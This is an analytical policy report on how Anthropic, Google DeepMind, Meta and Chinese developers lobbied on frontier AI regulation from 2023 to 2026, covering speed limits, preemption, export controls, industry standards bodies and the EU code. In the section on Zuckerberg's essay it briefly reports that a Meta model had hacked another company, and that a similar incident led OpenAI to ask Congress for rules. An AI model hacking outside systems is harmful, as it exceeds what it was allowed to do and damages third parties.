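In June Amodei had asked for a power to block releases. The November version also covers training. This matters because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and the model would help to build the next one during that time. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also considered slowing progress by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. He preferred blocking unsafe models, because a company could then get its model approved by making it safer. A federal AI standards centre could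 decide when a pause was necessary, if Congress gave it the power.

The speed limit constrains recursive self-improvement by making each new model wait before it helps build the next. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26. At today's pace, a two-week wait therefore changes little. Longer waits would matter most if AI did nearly all the research and could otherwise produce a new generation every few weeks. That may not be far off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Anthropic had recently reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

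Lawmakers would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", the phrase in Amodei's proposal that triggers the wait. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count.

Amodei's public and private requests differed on preemption. In the November essay, he wanted federal law to be a floor that states could exceed in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But a draft bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices leaked in October. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the company's June proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, including some on pacing.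 Mowshowitz objected that the text still showed what Anthropic was prepared to ask for (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Between the leak and the November essay, critics attacked the draft and Democrats won control of Congress. Anthropic may have offered preemption to win Republican votes and then no longer needed to. If so, its new position is partly a response to the election, and a forecaster who has already accounted for the election result shouldn't treat the position as entirely separate evidence.

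### Export controls and a deal with China

Anthropic has supported controls on chip exports since its 2023 testimony and has lobbied on them in every quarter examined above. In June Amodei called for tighter controls and for a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder called this Cold War logic. Three months later he also wanted an agreement on AI safety with China, the main target of the controls.

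He sees the two as compatible because he thinks a longer American lead allows a longer slowdown. In January he argued that controls would slow authoritarian states and so give democracies time to be careful. In September he added that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise China would overtake them. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI's benefits are large and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

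The numbers in Amodei's essays don't quite fit this plan. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation by the full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a one-year lead. To gain two years, the US would need either a much longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

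Export controls may make an agreement with China on AI limits harder to reach. SALT, the arms talks that Anthropic has cited as a model, produced its first treaty in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up with the US in the number of long-range missiles. Amodei would ask China to accept limits while it was behind and the US was still denying it chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act before it lost the chance. The Toda Peace Institute considers a coalition of democracies too narrow and wants the United Nations to begin a process on verification.

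A government that has denied China chips could also offer to relax the ban in return for inspections. But Amodei opposes relaxing the controls, which leaves little to offer China except safety itself. His request for export controls is much more likely to succeed than his other request, because Washington would only have to tighten a policy it already has. Anthropic's lobbying on chips is therefore not a sign that a deal with China is coming.

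Anthropic has also lost revenue because of its position on China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, which Amodei later said had cost it several hundred million dollars. But Anthropic gains something from export controls on chips, because chips that American firms can't sell to China remain available to buyers like Anthropic.

### What Anthropic gave up, and what it took back

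In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, whatever other developers did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

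The pledge was a valuable signal mainly because keeping it might one day have required a great sacrifice from Anthropic. Anthropic removed it as its models were nearing the point where that might happen, so forecasters should give less weight to any company's promise to stop later. Kaplan's explanation is also an argument for binding limits, since a law would stop competitors too. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic wants a law, but it shows that voluntary commitments can't replace one.

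The autumn's voluntary steps are harder to dismiss. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture now have employee-like access inside Anthropic. Such access is riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, because the evaluators are more likely to find something embarrassing, so granting it can be a credible signal. But without a law requiring this access, Anthropic can end it.

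Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

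The delay probably set progress back by less than six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on one of the essay's footnotes. In the footnote, Amodei says that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, though far from all. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. He calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

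Investors did not treat the delay as expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic had listed less than two weeks earlier, that rise would be worth around $100 billion. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking, which had circulated over the weekend, may have contributed. But if caution raises a company's share price, an insincere company could also delay a release, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity than its length suggests.

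### The capture dispute

David Sacks, the president's adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and repeated the charge against the November plan more than a year later. Amodei's plan addresses much of Sacks's complaint about the fixed costs of audits by exempting companies that are not near the frontier, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, however, startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them.

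A rule that applies only at the frontier differs from the usual case of raising rivals' costs. If Anthropic must wait 90 days and a smaller competitor doesn't have to, the competitor has 90 days to catch up. The accusation of regulatory capture fits export controls better, since their burden falls mostly on others.

Cohere's objection is about who would write the rules, as the title of its *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* indicates. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made his "cartel" accusation the day after Amodei's September essay. "Cartel" fits coordination among democracies better than the other two steps, because developers who agree to hold back new products limit supply, whatever their motive. Amodei's request for government support partly answers the accusation, since officials could then check that an agreement covers only safety, but it doesn't settle who would take part.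 If the three leading laboratories draft the standards, they can choose tests that their own models already pass.

Some critics who want strict regulation agree with Gomez. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump foolish to say that no regulation was needed but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The November essay partly addressed their concern by proposing that government, not industry, should have the power to block a model.

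### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a harsher criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the Center's 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction. The new statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

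The accusation about pledges is correct, and the organisers cite the February decision, although Anthropic announced that change openly. The charge of racing is also fair as a description. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up everyone else. He defends it with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company that adopts good practices pushes its competitors to copy them. He says, for example, that when recruits tell rival firms they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those firms become more interested in it. He offers no measure of how often this happens, and the opposite effect is at least as plausible, because rivals that fall behind Anthropic have a reason to hurry.

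The charge that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving is weaker. Anthropic asked for audits, evaluators and a government veto that would apply to its own models, and it opposed the 2025 moratorium that much of the industry wanted. The best evidence for the charge is the leaked draft's preemption of state laws.

The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists scientists who fear superintelligence alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued for a halt, also signed. So did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business depends on freely available models. Some signatories think Anthropic is moving too fast, and others think it wants too much control. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about which laws could pass,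 but it is a warning that a bill Anthropic backs may lose allies among safety advocates while gaining none in an administration that is fighting the company in court.

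## Google DeepMind's and Meta's positions, 2023 to 2026

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic usually set out what their companies want from governments, but Google has sent governments two different messages. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has called for international oversight since 2023, while Google's policy office has asked for lighter and mostly American rules. Among the large American developers, Meta has opposed binding limits most consistently.

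### Hassabis: from a world body to an American one

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for them. He said they might later add an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre that European countries fund jointly, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI systems. In February 2025 he suggested a CERN for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the mental abilities of a human), an agency to watch for unsafe projects, and a "technical UN" in which many countries would decide how to use the results.

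He made these suggestions in interviews and did not name a date, a threshold or a government that should act first, so they committed him to almost nothing. At Bletchley the British government announced an international scientific report on AI, which resembled the panel he had described. But officials had been preparing the summit since June, so he was probably repeating an idea already in circulation.

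On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, reversed the order and put an American body first. He proposed the standards body that OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to help build, modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above its thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would hand over such models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US, including foreign and open-weight models. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped that other countries would then build shared standards on the American ones.

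The second stage of this plan sets a binding limit, which his earlier suggestions were too vague to do. It is also closer to what Washington might accept, the US having refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories before he published the plan. He described the signals from the administration as "very positive" and thought its improvised handling of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June had been a wake-up call. He wanted the new body to be working by the end of the year.

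The briefings make the plan a better signal than its text alone would be, because Hassabis knew how officials had reacted and the public did not. A reader in July had reason to think the White House would accept some industry-run scheme, and in September it did, though only a voluntary one. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* listed Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the plan's admirers, but this praise from competitors is less informative because Hassabis had already told Axios that the other laboratory leaders broadly agreed with him.

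### Google's version: the FARO

Google's policy office asked for something different during the same years. In June 2023, a month after Altman requested a licensing agency, Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields with help from a central technical institute. In March 2025, weeks after Hassabis had spoken of a technical UN, Google asked the White House to preempt state laws on frontier models and complained that export controls burdened American cloud companies.

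By June 2026 Google had moved closer to his position. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. The board would include both independent directors and company representatives. A company would have to join after developing a frontier model, which at first could mean one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in California's failed SB 1047. The FARO would then replace that number with a test of whether a model could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

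Each member would publish its own safety framework, setting out risk levels and the precautions each requires. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents and report to the FARO in confidence, and the company could fix problems before the report became final.

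Such an audit tests whether a developer keeps its promises more than whether its models are safe. A developer that promised ten weeks of testing and did nine would fail, even though one that promised one week and did it would pass. Google accepts that audits of the models themselves could follow once the FARO has standards to audit against, but it gives no date.

| | Google's FARO (June 2026) | Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) |
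|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | The body tests the model |
| If a model does poorly | Unclear | No deployment in the US, once testing is mandatory |
| Power over the pace of development | None mentioned | May coordinate a slowdown |
| Other countries | Agree to recognise American verification | Develop shared international standards |

Google is also vague about whether the scheme would bind anyone. It describes the organizations it uses as models, such as FINRA, as private bodies that write and enforce binding rules. But Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which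 oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulating body. If so, any of the three departments would probably need a new law from Congress.

One of Google's own examples shows how long voluntary standards can take to become binding. American power companies founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a blackout in 1965 and followed its standards voluntarily for decades. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Industry support for a standards body was therefore a much poorer guide to when the binding rule would come than the second blackout was.

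An article in Tech Policy Press objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem, since only national security risks from frontier AI would get a new regulator and existing law would cover most other harms. The division is defensible because a chatbot that gives bad advice and a model that designs pathogens need different inspectors. But it would also leave most of the products Google sells outside the new regime.

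The part of Google's proposal that matters most for international rules is its call for governments to sign reciprocity agreements, under which a model verified by the FARO would automatically count as verified abroad. A European regulator that can now demand documents and commission its own tests would then accept a confidential American process instead, which could leave European governments with less control than they have today.

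### Which of the two governments hear

On 28 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, pressed Hassabis and Dario Amodei on how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later he called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact's four guardrails would require that humans can notice when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands.

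Hassabis endorsed the statement the same day. According to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, his post said that human oversight and safety standards that adapt as AI advances are essential both for managing its risks and for realising its potential. He did not ask for a treaty or penalties, and Burnham did not mention either in his guardrails.

The endorsement adds almost nothing for a forecaster, since the prime minister had already announced his policy. The telephone call is more interesting because Burnham went to Hassabis for a scientist's view of the danger, and what Hassabis told him may have influenced his compact. If so, the laboratory influenced the government before the public statement.

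Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, represented the company at the signing of the September accord in Washington, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord relies on companies' own controls and on outside audits, so it is closer to Google's white paper than to Hassabis's mandatory tests. Many other companies helped shape it, so the resemblance doesn't prove that officials listened to Google's policy office. It does suggest that where Hassabis and the white paper differ, the white paper is the better guide to what the current US government will accept.

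Hassabis also has less direct control than when he wrote his plan. He stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August, in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). By the time of his endorsement in November, he no longer ran the laboratory whose releases such rules would delay. His views may still shape Alphabet's, but only the company can commit Google to a rule.

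### Meta and open weights

Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023, and its policy positions followed from that choice. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights. That year, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a good AI future because it would prevent power from concentrating in a few companies.

Meta accepted limits that it would enforce itself. It signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a framework under which it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk of catastrophe and could not be made safe.

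Meta then became less enthusiastic about open weights. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence and wrote that it would have to be careful about what it published. Fortune (2025) contrasted the announcement with his 2024 defence of open source. By early 2026 Meta seemed to have given up open models for proprietary ones, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*.

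This change makes it possible to test why Meta opposes regulation. If Meta were mainly worried that a law on misuse would threaten published weights, its opposition should have softened once it stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Its behaviour in the summer of 2026 shows that its opposition did not soften. A desire to release products quickly and a dislike of outside control seem to explain it better.

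### The EU code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a rare comparison of Google and Meta, because both responded to the same text within the same three weeks. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The transparency chapter requires signatories to document their models on a standard form. The copyright chapter requires them to keep their web crawlers from bypassing paywalls and to give rights holders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. These providers promise to write a safety framework, assess each model for large-scale risks, generally let outside evaluators test it, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model when they put it on the market. If a model contributes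 to a serious incident, the provider must first report it within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

A company that refused to sign the code still had to comply with the law behind it. Non-signatories must prove compliance some other way, and the Commission warned them to expect more requests for information. More than two dozen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

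Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act's scope. He also cited more than 40 European companies that had asked the Commission to postpone the Act's rules. Google agreed to sign on 30 July, but Walker complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets.

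The two companies had similar objections but made opposite choices. Google seems to have signed for strategic reasons, since the law was coming anyway and signing made compliance easier. Meta refused even though this meant closer scrutiny, so its refusal is stronger evidence of its views than Google's signature. Meta also had less to lose by refusing than OpenAI or Anthropic would have, because it earns its European revenue from advertising and the US administration, which was hostile to EU technology rules, was likely to take its side.

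The EU's duties on general-purpose models began fifteen days after Kaplan's announcement despite Meta's refusal, and enforcement followed on schedule in August 2026. Opponents did gain something in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but the proposal left the duties on frontier developers in place.

Signatories have faced questions too. The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for further detail on safety incidents by November 2026. Meta has also had extra time for its older models, since models already on the EU market before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027.

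The signatures came too late to help predict the law, but they helped predict the companies' next moves, as eleven months later Meta was again the one that held back.

### "The Future Is for Everyone"

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta, the last major American developer without an agreement, to submit its models for security review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited the *New York Times*. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would carry out the reviews, which were voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). Meta replied, "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which Hale (2026) used as the title of an article.

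Zuckerberg set out his objections on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He mainly argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also argues that if everyone had an AI expert in cybersecurity, defenders would find and repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told reporters that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

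The argument is stronger for software than for biology. A defender can patch a computer in minutes, while a new vaccine takes months to reach people even if AI designs it in a day. Zuckerberg answers that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments should control physical materials instead of knowledge. But during those decades, making the compounds took rare skills, a barrier that capable models might remove. He would change his mind if harmful cases began to appear, but by then it could be too late to stop a contagious disease.

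He proposes that laboratories share checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) with the government and lend it engineers, so that officials could repair critical systems before the finished model came out. He rejects a fixed review period for every case, because even a two-month lead over foreign competitors is "incredibly valuable". The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed could use up half of such a lead. If officials could do all their testing on checkpoints, a review might cause very little delay, so the real disagreement is over whether the government may refuse a release.

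The same reasoning could support an international agreement. Zuckerberg concedes that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks might be safer. He objects to slowing down while rivals don't, and a limit that also bound Chinese developers, verified by inspections, would largely remove that objection. Yet he asks only for cooperation between laboratories and the US government, and as Pielemeier and colleagues found, he does not address whether countries should cooperate. His fear of centralised power may be the reason, since a world regulator would be highly centralised. He may also think such an agreement too unlikely to discuss.

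Zuckerberg's proposals closely fit Meta's interests. He supports export controls on chips, which slow foreign laboratories, but opposes restrictions on distillation and on foreign open models, and he promised that Meta would soon publish some open models again. He proposes that the independent directors on Meta's board approve the safety criteria for each release and check that it met them, and he recommends something similar for the whole industry. However, he holds most of Meta's voting power, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

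The timing makes Zuckerberg's resistance look firmer. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules within two months of a similar incident, while Meta still argued against a fixed review.

### What a change of mind would be worth

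Forecasters can measure how informative a statement is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that Congress will require government review of frontier models within a year. The numbers here are invented.

Anthropic will almost certainly ask for such a law again, with a probability of perhaps 95% if the law is coming and 90% if it isn't. Its request would multiply the odds that the law is coming by 95/90, or about 1.06, raising the forecast from 10% to 10.5%. Meta would rarely support the law, with a probability of perhaps 20% if it were coming and 2% if it weren't. Meta's support would therefore multiply the odds by 10, raising the forecast from 10% to about 53%. If Meta keeps opposing the law, the ratio is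 80/98, and the forecast falls only to about 8%.

The ratio would be large even if Meta were insincere, since a switch based only on its lobbyists' vote count would still be new information. As with the manufacturers' letter on Medicare, the switch would be much less informative if an election had already changed everyone's forecast.

Meta has shown small signs of movement. It went from holding out on government review in June to hoping to sign an agreement, and on 29 September it joined the White House accord, which includes outside audits that Zuckerberg's essay had not mentioned. Open Magazine reported that Zuckerberg said at the ceremony that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing, and stressed that the public needed confidence in the technology. But an invitation from the president is hard for any company to decline, the accord carries no penalties, and six weeks later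 Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. Agreeing to a voluntary audit is also consistent with Meta's conduct since it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

A real change in Meta's position would require the company to make a concession it has so far refused. It could sign the safety chapter of the EU code, as xAI did, or endorse a bill that lets officials block a release. Its lobbyists could also stop privately opposing such a bill, although the public probably would not learn of this until after the vote.

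## Chinese developers and the Chinese government

Chinese developers seldom publicly oppose their government's policies, so a forecaster learns little when they support one. Meta's support for a binding rule would be more informative because Meta usually opposes such rules in public. China also has no lobbying register, and its companies have no election campaigns to fund. Evidence of what Chinese developers want comes mainly from leaks, interviews and the rules that ministries publish.

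### How companies reach officials

Chinese companies deal with several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots before their public launch. The industry ministry promotes the sector, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), plays a central part in standards, safety tests and company pledges, according to *AI Safety in China #24* from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that often collaborates with the institutions it covers. CAICT also helps run the AI Industry Alliance, through which companies sign joint pledges. Much of the technical detail in Chinese regulation comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, whose working groups include company engineers.

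Officials sometimes change a rule after consulting on it. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI that would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules, published in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted systems not offered to the public. Companies would have welcomed both changes. But as Hacker and Pierson warned, a match between a policy and what companies want doesn't prove that companies caused it, and in this case economic officials also wanted the industry to grow.

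Companies' requests to foreigners are easier to observe, and they mostly concern chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) draws on conversations around the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July. The main complaints were about American export controls and the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Removal from the list was the goodwill gesture that people requested most. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes an industry concerned with chips, model registration, content rules and copyright, but not with limits on frontier capability.

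Several people at the conference also argued that chip controls undermine safety. The argument has some basis, since many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). But a company that wanted chips for any purpose would make the same argument.

### What companies have signed

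Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement from the same summit, so Zhipu went further than its government on what developers should promise. But the government had already acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI by signing the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

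In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, which closely resemble the Seoul text. The Carnegie Endowment saw the resemblance as the possible start of an international industry consensus. The signatures are weaker evidence that each company independently decided to support the commitments, because a ministry's think tank organised the pledge, and a company that wanted good relations with the ministry had reason to sign regardless of what it thought of the contents. It is best to count the signatures as one observation, much like a joint letter from companies with similar interests.

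Companies renewed the pledge at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not take part and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly. DeepSeek's absence suggests that signing was at least partly voluntary, which would make a signature slightly more informative than a compulsory one. However, the companies faced no penalty for breaking their earlier promises.

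These pledges may be more useful as a guide to what officials are preparing. The alliance had 13 companies sign commitments on the safety of AI agents before OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread widely in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 then drafted a guide to using such agents safely, from installation to removal. Anyone who had noticed the pledge had some warning that guidance on agents was likely. Because the alliance has close ties to the state, the pledge was closer to an early official signal than to a company's own view.

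### The state's international proposals

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and supported United Nations talks on an international governing body. In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the plan but no clear means of carrying them out, and it called the proposed organisation's details and timetable vague. Details were still sparse that autumn, when Xi repeated the proposal abroad, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

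On 16 July 2026, less than a year after the proposal, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Pakistan, but the US, Britain and the EU did not sign. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called it a natural development of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

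The signed agreement shows that China is willing to found and host an institution, but the institution's stated aims do not include inspections or limits on what members' companies may develop. Much of the organisation's early work concerns access to AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes the organisation's purpose as closing the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries.

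No major Chinese developer is known to have called for an organisation like WAICO before the government proposed it, but companies helped make it attractive. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the strongest models in the world, just before the 2026 conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, downloadable models of this quality support China's diplomacy and its bid to set rules. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish the weights anyway, so the release isn't evidence that it wanted the organisation.

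At home, the government has been slower to add binding rules on frontier risks. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new legal duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the regulator has become more cautious about binding law and instead relies on annual updates to TC260's safety framework. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, and the regulator also drew attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biological attacks that month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

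### A founder's disagreement

In the summer of 2026, one company founder did depart from a policy that officials were discussing. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, perhaps including open-weight ones. According to the research firm Trivium China, the commerce ministry hosted the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part.

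On 12 July Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, wrote that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible, and that security comes from participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted the awkward timing. Tang's view was unsurprising, because Zhipu gives away its models and would have lost foreign users under the export limits under discussion. Like the private letters that Broockman used to study Medicare, a memo to staff is probably a better record of what its writer wants than a public statement. But this memo added little to a forecast of export limits, because Reuters had already reported the talks.

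Tang was not really defying official policy either, because his view matched President Xi's public position. Five days later, Xi used his speech at the Shanghai conference to urge countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, a position at odds with the ministry's private plan.

In October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies would have to register in advance for some exports until the list was final. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases. The draft therefore seems narrower than the general limits on advanced models that officials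 discussed in July.

Companies may have won that concession in the private talks, or officials may have adjusted to Xi's speech. The motive for the controls is also uncertain. One contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, could not tell whether the idea came from concern about AI safety or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad. If the government fears leaks, it might be unwilling to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

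### Replies to the American calls for a slowdown

When Dario Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, the Chinese government replied before any leading Chinese developer did. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. On 18 September the state newspaper Global Times published *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The newspaper interviewed analysts at universities and research institutes, who accused the American companies of turning a temporary lead into permanent barriers, and quoted David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

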